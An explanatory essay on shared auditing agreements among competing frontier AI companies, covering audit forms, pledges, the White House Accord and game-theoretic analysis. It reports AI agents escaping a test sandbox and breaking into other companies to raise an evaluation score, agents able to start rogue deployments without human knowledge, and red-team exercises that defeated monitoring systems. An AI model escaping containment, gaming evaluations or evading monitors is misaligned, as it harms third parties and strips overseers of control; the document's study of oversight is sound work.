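# Shared auditing agreements among competing AI companies

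## What is a shared auditing agreement, and why would rivals want one?

In a shared auditing agreement, competing companies accept audits on the understanding that the others do too. A company that joins is called a participant. The idea now matters to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

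Suppose three companies are each about to release a new model. An outside team asks each for six weeks with its model before release, along with internal records and interviews with engineers. Each company would learn something useful. But a company that waits while the other two go ahead may lose customers for good, so each, deciding alone, refuses. If all three waited, none would fall behind, so each would accept the scrutiny, despite the burden, if it knew the others faced it too.

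### Auditing a model and auditing a company

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack or whether it deceives its users. An audit is a broader, independent check of a company's safety and security claims, models and practices, in which the auditor uses non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify particular claims, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in a training run, and measure the company's systems and practices against a standard, which may be the law, industry practice or the company's own published policy.

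A company that tests its own model is running an evaluation, and so is an outsider who tests a public product from an ordinary account. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no better access than ordinary users.

An audit of a single model can give a misleading picture of the company that built it. Frontier AI companies run many models, including research versions that only staff use and that may have wider permissions than the public product, so auditing the flagship model leaves the rest unexamined. The audited model may also behave differently if the company later relaxes a filter or connects it to a new tool. And a thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without the safeguards that the auditor approved. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including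 its computing hardware and how its managers decide what to train and release.

OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluation organisation that has been preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, because an auditor who arrives just before release is too late to stop an accident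 that happened during development. If rivals agree only to model audits, each can still do its riskiest work where the auditor can't see it.

### What an audit costs and what it offers

An audit takes more time the more certain the auditor wants to be. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends between a few weeks and a few months on one system. The next level takes at least several months, during which the auditor interviews staff in the safety, security, policy and product teams and reads decision records, incident reports and samples of training logs. At the third level, the lead auditor stays for years. Audits also take up staff time, and the engineers who can answer an auditor's questions are often the ones the company most wants working on its next model. An auditor who works alongside the developers may not delay a release, but a company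 that must wait for a verdict before release loses all the time it spends waiting.

Companies also worry that audits could expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had AI research stolen. Each outsider with deep access adds another way for training methods to leak, and the worry is greater when one auditor examines several competitors. Auditors can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality terms or by dividing the work so that no single person sees everything.

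A bad finding can also force a company to hold back a product, and publishing it can drive away customers. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors may refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear that a company will sue them if an honest report lowers its share price.

An audit can give a company early warning of safety problems. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. An audit also gives a company credibility with people who cannot judge a model for themselves, such as business customers, insurers and government buyers. It may also serve as evidence in court that the company took reasonable care.

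A company can get both of these benefits without its rivals' help. If the benefits were large enough, each company would seek out an auditor in its own interest, and no agreement would be necessary. Manufacturers, for example, pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify consumer products because shoppers avoid goods without the mark. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of market reward to help but doubt it will be enough. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, give low priority to selling to outside customers, and others may see a short-term gain in cutting corners. Careful companies might then be the only ones to submit to audits and bear the cost.

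Other benefits depend on rivals taking part. One is protection from the harm that one company's accident can do to its competitors. The Three Mile Island accident set back the whole nuclear industry, and the 2008 Chinese milk scandal left buyers distrustful of many producers for years, regardless of their individual records. Another benefit is reassurance. Brundage and colleagues argue that competing states take fewer risks when a neutral party can confirm that the others are keeping to shared safety commitments. The same seems true of companies, but an audit reassures rivals only when the news is good. A report that a rival is reckless or far ahead could instead make everyone hurry.

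A shared auditing agreement helps most with the delay that audits cause. Delay hurts a company mainly because its competitors aren't waiting, so it does less harm once they wait too. Audits also take staff time and can lead to leaked secrets or embarrassing findings, and these problems stay much the same whatever rivals do. The case for an agreement is therefore strongest when a company's main objection to audits is lost time, and weakest when it mainly fears what an auditor would find.

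### The pressure not to go first

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives an early account of why time matters so much. It starts from ordinary product safety, where customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. These forces are each weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and in 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI.

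Competition weakens AI companies' incentives to work on safety. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety work. Once everyone has done so, the companies stand in roughly the same order as before, but all of their systems are riskier. Every company would have preferred that nobody cut anything, yet none can bring that about by its own restraint. Economists call this a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues observe that drug companies also hurry to market, but regulation and liability have made unsafe drugs so expensive that the companies keep safety at a tolerable level.

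The argument assumes that the first company to market gains a worthwhile advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be false. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they have done better than the pioneers. If this held for frontier AI, a few weeks' delay would do companies little harm, and they could accept audits without waiting for one another. Askell and colleagues present their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. They add that the problem is worse when the front-runners are close together, because a small gain in speed could then change their order.

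They go on to list what makes cooperation easier:

- each company is confident that the others will cooperate;
- everyone gains a lot if all cooperate;
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not;
- a company gains little by cheating on those who cooperate;
- everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Openness to outside oversight helps with several of these, in their view. It gives companies reason to trust one another, reduces the temptation to cheat and makes a careful company less likely to be left exposed. The companies can agree on a level of care and still compete over research, products and customers.

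Seven years later, employees of the companies described the same pressure. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories warned that AI may soon automate AI research and so advance faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting a deliberate pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

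The open letter is good evidence of what well-placed insiders believe, but weaker evidence of how strong the pressure is. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but they were self-selected and a small minority. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a tally based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which they made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, and notes the absence of SpaceX, home of the AI developer xAI. Executives also have an incentive to say that they cannot slow down alone, since it excuses them for carrying on. Yet Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training. A company can therefore halt alone for a time, at least when the danger is its own and obvious. Accepting an audit is harder, because the company must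 give up time and privacy to look for a danger that may not exist.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, had long hoped that AI companies could instead compete to be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes this "race to the top" as Anthropic's aim. By September 2026 he had decided that investing in safety was not enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly.

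### Audits as the basis for other promises

A promise to slow down is much harder to check than a promise about a product, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but can't readily see how large a training run it has started or how much of its research it has handed over to AI. Departing staff and the press reveal only some of this. A company that suspects a rival of cheating has to decide whether to keep holding back based on rumours, so suspicion could end the arrangement even if everyone had kept their word.

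Askell and colleagues note that some parties to the debate over autonomous weapons have cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason to reject strict rules. Where regulation is missing, they argue, companies need some way to show one another that they are following the norms they have agreed on. Audits could provide this evidence, and without them or an equally good source of inside information, no company could tell whether the others were keeping a promise to slow down. This is why company leaders who called for slower development in September 2026 put outside evaluators first, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. Auditors cannot decide what the promise should be, so someone else must set a limit on the pace of development and define it precisely enough for an auditor to check.

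### Two conditions and a claim about failure

For a shared auditing agreement to hold, companies must first submit to audits, and it may need all of them to do so. A company that stays out keeps the time that the others give up, and its accidents can still damage them all. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, calls on all frontier AI companies to bring in independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues think that some of the safety benefits come even when only some companies take part, but that the full benefits need wide participation.

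The agreement also depends on proper handling, which covers both the quality of the audits and what happens to the findings. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want evaluators that the companies neither own nor govern, that keep full editorial control and that accept no payment tied to their findings. Apollo Research warns that outside evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions. Bad handling can leave rivals worse off than no audit would, because if an auditor wrongly clears one company, the others relax their guard.

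The collapse of an agreement would not necessarily hurt every participant equally. A company that quits first, while the others are still waiting for their auditors, gains time at their expense. The race that Askell and colleagues describe offers some support for equal harm, because the companies end up in much the same order as before and all have riskier systems. But that result assumes that the companies are in similar positions and all abandon restraint together.

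## What forms can it take, and what have AI companies agreed to?

Competing AI companies can agree to be audited in at least four ways. They can test one another's models, each promise to hire an auditor, share a single auditor, or set up a body that writes and enforces standards. These forms differ in who does the auditing, who sees the results, and what happens after a bad result. So far the companies have mostly relied on promises. By early December 2026, six had promised to hire outside auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI had named theirs.

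### Companies testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models that the other had already released. In August they published paired reports under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Both companies relaxed some of the filters that normally surround their models so that the tester could see how the models themselves behaved.

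Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and got more wrong.

When rivals test each other, the tester sees the results first, and the public sees only what the two companies publish. The developer decides for itself whether to act on a bad result.

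A rival has the staff and computing power to test a model well, and its tests may catch faults that the developer's own tests miss. But it gains if the other company looks bad, and few companies would show a competitor their training methods or unreleased models. The 2025 exercise evaluated public products and fell well short of an audit. Commercial disputes can also interfere with testing. In the month the reports came out, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models over an alleged breach of its terms, though Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety testing.

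### Parallel pledges with separate auditors

In one form, each company publicly promises to accept audits, then picks its own auditor and signs its own contract. The auditor reports to the company and, as far as the contract allows, to the public. Rivals learn only what the public learns. After a bad result, the company's managers or board decide what to do, perhaps under pressure from customers or the press.

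Parallel pledges are the easiest form to start because the companies do not need to sign a common contract or exchange confidential information. But "we have an auditor" can mean very different things at different companies. One auditor may spend a year with full access to training records while another spends two weeks with a finished model.

An earlier set of pledges gives some idea of how reliably AI companies keep them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, counted twelve companies that had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not yet done so. Publishing a protocol is also much easier than letting an outsider check whether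 the company follows it.

### A mutual auditor

A mutual auditor examines several competitors and can tell each of them about relevant results at the others. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe it as one version of a broader scheme for responding to dangerous abilities in AI models. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
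2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The four versions differ in what makes the developers pause. Suppose there are three developers, and company A's newest model turns out to be able to carry out a serious cyberattack without help.

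- In the voluntary version, A pauses of its own accord. Companies B and C should then pause too, but only public pressure pushes them to.
- In the version with a collective agreement, all three have settled in advance which results call for a pause. When A's model fails, B and C have already promised to stop as well.
- In the mutual auditor version, the three companies use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. The auditor finds the fault in A's model and the pause applies to all three.
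- In the legal version, the law requires all three to run the tests and to pause if they discover dangerous capabilities.

If A tests its own model, B and C depend on A to report a result that A has a strong reason to hide. A mutual auditor already has the result, and can warn B and C about the dangerous ability without revealing A's model or how A built it. A also loses less by failing than it would under separate audits, because its rivals do not get ahead while it fixes the problem.

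B may have to stop work because of faults in A's model, even if B's own model passed and does not share them. The argument for stopping B is that developers working at a similar scale tend to reach similar abilities at around the same time, so a danger in A's model today could be in B's within months. This argument is more convincing for an ability such as hacking, which tends to come with general skill, than for a fault that A introduced by careless training. Alaga and Schuett also see competition law as a serious obstacle, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

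METR comes closest to this role. METR (2025) said in a progress report that it planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public, industry-wide risk assessments. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. METR has also run much the same test at two competitors. One of its staff members spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR later ran a three-week exercise against OpenAI's systems with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, according to the accounts METR published in March and October 2026.

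METR is a common auditor, but not a mutual one in Alaga and Schuett's sense. The companies have not agreed to pause when METR finds a fault at a competitor. Rivals learn of its findings mainly from its public reports, after each company has had a chance to remove confidential details.

### An industry standards body

A standards body would write one set of rules for its members. It would either approve the auditors that members may hire or employ inspectors itself. The reports would go to both the body and the audited company. Members might see one another's full reports, only a grade, or only whether a company had passed. A company that failed would have some time to correct the fault, and would lose its certificate or membership if it didn't.

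This form makes audits comparable, which parallel pledges do not. It also lets the other members respond to a company's failure without abandoning the arrangement. But the companies would first have to agree on the rules, and the strictest member would have to bargain with the most reluctant.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop and share safety practices. It could one day write standards for audits, but it does not inspect its members.

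### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was the year's first exercise to cover several frontier AI companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers). Each company also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used AI and how it monitored that use.

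METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be made public. It then wrote one public report on whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents from February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

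The companies had no right to approve the public report, and saw a draft only a week before publication, as a courtesy. METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, in which some companies had to approve its reports. Other terms favoured the companies. They could remove confidential information, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor important to the assessment. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies it assesses.

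The term most damaging to a shared agreement allowed a company to withdraw without any announcement at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. A company that accepts scrutiny because its rivals do needs to know when one of them drops out. Under the pilot's terms, it might have learned this only when the report appeared without the rival's name, and even then it could not have been sure that the rival had ever joined.

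METR's terms also varied from one job to the next. OpenAI had accepted a joint report that it could not veto. In June 2026, a month after that report, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did this work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay calling for slower development. As a first step, it proposed that every frontier AI company give ongoing access to a team of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to judge the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the bank supervisors who sometimes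 work alongside a bank's own staff.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now", and called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it. Coordination would begin with the second step, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

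Anthropic is willing to go first with audits, even though a company that does so is expected to fall behind its competitors. One reason may be that embedded evaluators need not delay a release, so the company loses little time. It would lose time by slowing down, and Amodei wanted the other companies to slow down too.

Altman replied the same day, pledging that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Backing a slowdown in general commits a company to much less than promising to let evaluators in.

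Altman's quick reply fits Amodei's reason for acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a company can improve its competitors' practices by setting an example. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence. In this case, a rival did make the same promise within a day, but it was slower to carry it out.

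A week after the essay, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators in the company. Anthropic would pay for the work itself, but it conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### The White House Accord

The promises became collective on 29 September, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the AI developer that is now part of Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

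1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

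The Accord's audit is narrower than the scrutiny Amodei proposed. The outside auditor has to judge whether a company's controls work, and a company could arrange that without giving anyone unrestricted access to its offices. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, which is also responsible for acting on a bad result. None of the four commitments gives the public or the other signatories a right to see the report.

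The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Mascellino, the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could grow into a standards body, but the companies haven't given them the power to inspect anyone.

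The Accord covers most of the leading American developers but leaves out some of their largest competitors. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both develop AI models and METR counts both among the companies with published safety policies. No Chinese developer signed.

### Anthropic's evaluators

On 15 October Anthropic became the first of the six to describe an embedded team. It had begun giving METR staff employee-like access, and METR would publish the results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July.

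The six members of the METR team worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but EconoTimes noted that the company could require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

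Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. An evaluator who had seen all the information could instead give the public reasoned conclusions. The public and Anthropic's rivals would then have to take more on trust.

The team's work soon led to a public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one in October and the other on 5 November.

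### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor would get the access its task required. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's list of what this might include: model checkpoints (copies saved at stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers.

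Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that a model tries to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it. They would check four claims: that training does not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo planned two public reports. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

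METR's main task was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Within agreed limits on access and resources, METR could set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors had missed. The two organisations had also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

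Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, took on a smaller job. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that would run from early December 2026 to around mid-January 2027. Transluce staff would judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Transluce would accept no payment, although OpenAI would cover its computing costs and had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Transluce could ask for more access, and OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. Transluce would publish what it had asked for and what it received.

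Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If evaluators at other companies did the same, outsiders could at least compare the terms each had worked under.

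Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is the least like an auditor. Its findings would go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who would use them to improve safety, though it would also publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work, and he noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to the same report, Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts somewhat in favour of its independence. But a company that helps improve a system is poorly placed to assess it independently for outsiders.

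The programme fell short of the promise Altman made in September. NPR found the pilot much more restrictive than the access he had described, and Transluce warned that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the commitments it had made with five other companies under the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but he points out that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord requires only an external auditor, and OpenAI had four assessors, so it could meet the Accord's requirement without providing the access Altman had promised.

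OpenAI may widen the access later. It and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. The existing programme already does some of what Apollo Research asked for after the July break-in, because METR will examine a training run and not just a finished model. The main difference from Anthropic's arrangement is that most of OpenAI's assessors will have to ask before they follow up something unexpected, while evaluators with employee-like access can do so freely.

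### The December deadlines

The Accord had set no dates. The companies agreed on them with the White House's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan lists what each of the six companies has now committed to do:

| What each company will do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
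| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary, and a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They also arrive up to a month before a company needs to have any standards for them to check. Because those standards are internal, six auditors could measure six companies against six different sets of rules, and a company with easy standards could pass its audit while a stricter rival fails.

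The task force may supply something more uniform. It adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability". Amodei wants a law on frontier AI that would replace each company's promise with a common duty. His November essay includes both audits and embedded evaluators among five principles for such a law.

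Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia do not appear to have named an auditor under the Accord by early December. Google and Meta have some experience of outside scrutiny, because they gave METR access to internal models and confidential information for the spring pilot. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. SpaceX and Nvidia did not take part in the pilot, but xAI and Nvidia have both published safety policies, so an auditor would at least have something to check them against.

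If these four companies also turn to METR, that one nonprofit could examine all six signatories. It could then act as a mutual auditor, but only if the companies let it share findings among them.

### One agreement or several

In early December 2026 the signatories' arrangements looked like this:

| Company | Auditor | Access | Publication rights | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff in its offices with employee-like access | METR publishes without a company veto; Anthropic can redact | Pledged as ongoing |
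| Anthropic | Accenture and SecureBio | Accenture embeds evaluators; SecureBio's access is unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff with limited access to training, tests and internal use | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions | After four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Checkpoints and records from its largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Transluce | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Public report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions | About mid-January 2027; follow-up planned |
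| OpenAI | Goodfire | Inner workings of models | Some findings made public as work proceeds | Unclear |
| Google | None named under the Accord; METR in the spring pilot | In the pilot, internal models and confidential information | In the pilot, METR published without approval; Google could redact | Pilot assessment period ended 16 March 2026 |
| Meta | None named under the Accord; METR in the spring pilot | Same pilot terms as Google | Same pilot terms as Google | Pilot assessment period ended 16 March 2026 |
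| SpaceX (xAI) | None named; due by 31 December 2026 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | None named; due by 31 December 2026 | – | – | – |

None of these pledges is openly conditional on the others. Anthropic called its own unilateral. Altman made his in response to Anthropic's, but he did not say he would let evaluators in only while Anthropic does. The Accord comes closest to a joint undertaking. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Six competitors signed it on the same day and later accepted the same deadlines. But its reported terms include no clause delaying its effect until a stated set of companies has joined, and none releasing a company from its promise if another breaks its own.

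However, companies can have a shared auditing agreement without a written condition if they have a common understanding, and executives who sign together at the White House probably do. In that loose sense, the Accord is the weakest kind of shared auditing agreement, a set of parallel pledges with a common timetable.

Each company still negotiates its own audit contract and decides how much its auditor may see. If Meta gave its auditor only two weeks with a finished model, the Accord would give Anthropic no right to object, and Anthropic might never find out. The first real evidence of an unwritten condition may come if one of the six companies misses the 31 December deadline and the other five have to decide whether to carry on.

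## Does every company have to accept audits?

Whether the other five would keep accepting audits depends on how much an audit benefits a company when one of its rivals has refused. The following example uses invented numbers.

Four equally strong companies decide at the same time whether to accept audits. A company that accepts loses 2, counting staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. If all four accept, each also gains 5 from the agreement, for a net gain of 3. If any company refuses, those that accepted still lose 2 and gain nothing. A company that refuses while the other three accept gets t, the value of the time and customers it wins while they are busy with their auditors. In every other case, a company that refuses gets 0.

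| What the other three do | Accept | Refuse, if t = 1 | Refuse, if t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| At least one refuses | −2 | 0 | 0 |

With t = 1, a company's best choice depends on what its rivals do. If the other three accept, the company earns 3 by accepting and only 1 by refusing. If any of them refuses, the company loses 2 by accepting and nothing by refusing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the others to cooperate. The outcomes where all four accept and where all four refuse are both stable, because no company can do better by changing its choice alone.

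With t = 4, a company does better by refusing audits no matter what its rivals do, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if they accept and 0 instead of −2 if they refuse. All four companies can work this out, so they all refuse and get 0, although each would get 3 if they all accepted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every party has a reason to defect even though all would gain if nobody did.

In an assurance game, a company will accept audits if it believes its rivals will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would refuse even if it were certain that its rivals would accept, so somebody has to change the payoffs.

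Axios called the AI companies' reluctance to slow down alone a "prisoner's dilemma", but Anthropic's own statements suggest an assurance game, in which a company prefers to slow down if its rivals do too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes Anthropic's offer in June 2026 to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep that promise, because once its rivals had stopped, it would gain most by carrying on. However, the offer is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave, because Anthropic gave up nothing by making it.

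How much a company gains by refusing audits that its rivals accept depends mostly on how long the audits delay releases. Embedded evaluators need not delay a release, so a company would save little time by turning them away. But if every participant has to wait six weeks for a verdict before each release, and the leaders are only weeks apart, a company that refuses could take first place. The same companies could therefore be in an assurance game over embedded evaluators and a prisoner's dilemma over audits that delay releases.

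### How sure a company has to be

Take t = 1, and suppose that a company thinks each of its three rivals will accept with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all three accept is q³. Accepting brings 5 with that probability and costs 2 for certain, so on average it is worth 5q³ − 2. Refusing is worth q³. Accepting pays if

5q³ − 2 ≥ q³,

which means that q³ must be at least one half and q at least about 0.79. With six companies there are five rivals to worry about, and q must be at least about 0.87. A company that is 80% sure of each rival would accept in a group of four and refuse in a group of six.

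A larger t makes the test harder to pass. At t = 2, a company in a group of four needs to be about 87% sure of each rival, and that figure rises toward 100% as t approaches 3.

The calculation assumes that rivals decide independently, so it may overstate how hard it is for larger groups to agree. Whatever the group's size, a company with t = 1 needs an even chance that all the others will accept. If the others are likely to decide the same way, the company can be that confident without being nearly certain of each one. A joint signing at the White House may help, even though it isn't binding, because each executive sees the others commit to the same text on the same day and knows that the others saw it too.

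### The weakest-link experiments

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested how people behave when one participant can spoil the result for everyone. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played several rounds of a game in which every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. For each round, the experimenters paid each student 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own effort. They generally announced only the lowest effort after the round.

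If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Nobody had a reason to cheat on a group that was choosing 7, since a student who dropped to 6 would earn 10 cents less. A student's only reason to choose a lower number was doubt that all the others would choose 7.

That was enough to drive effort down. The students' choices varied widely at first and then fell, and within ten rounds 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 84% immediately chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds.

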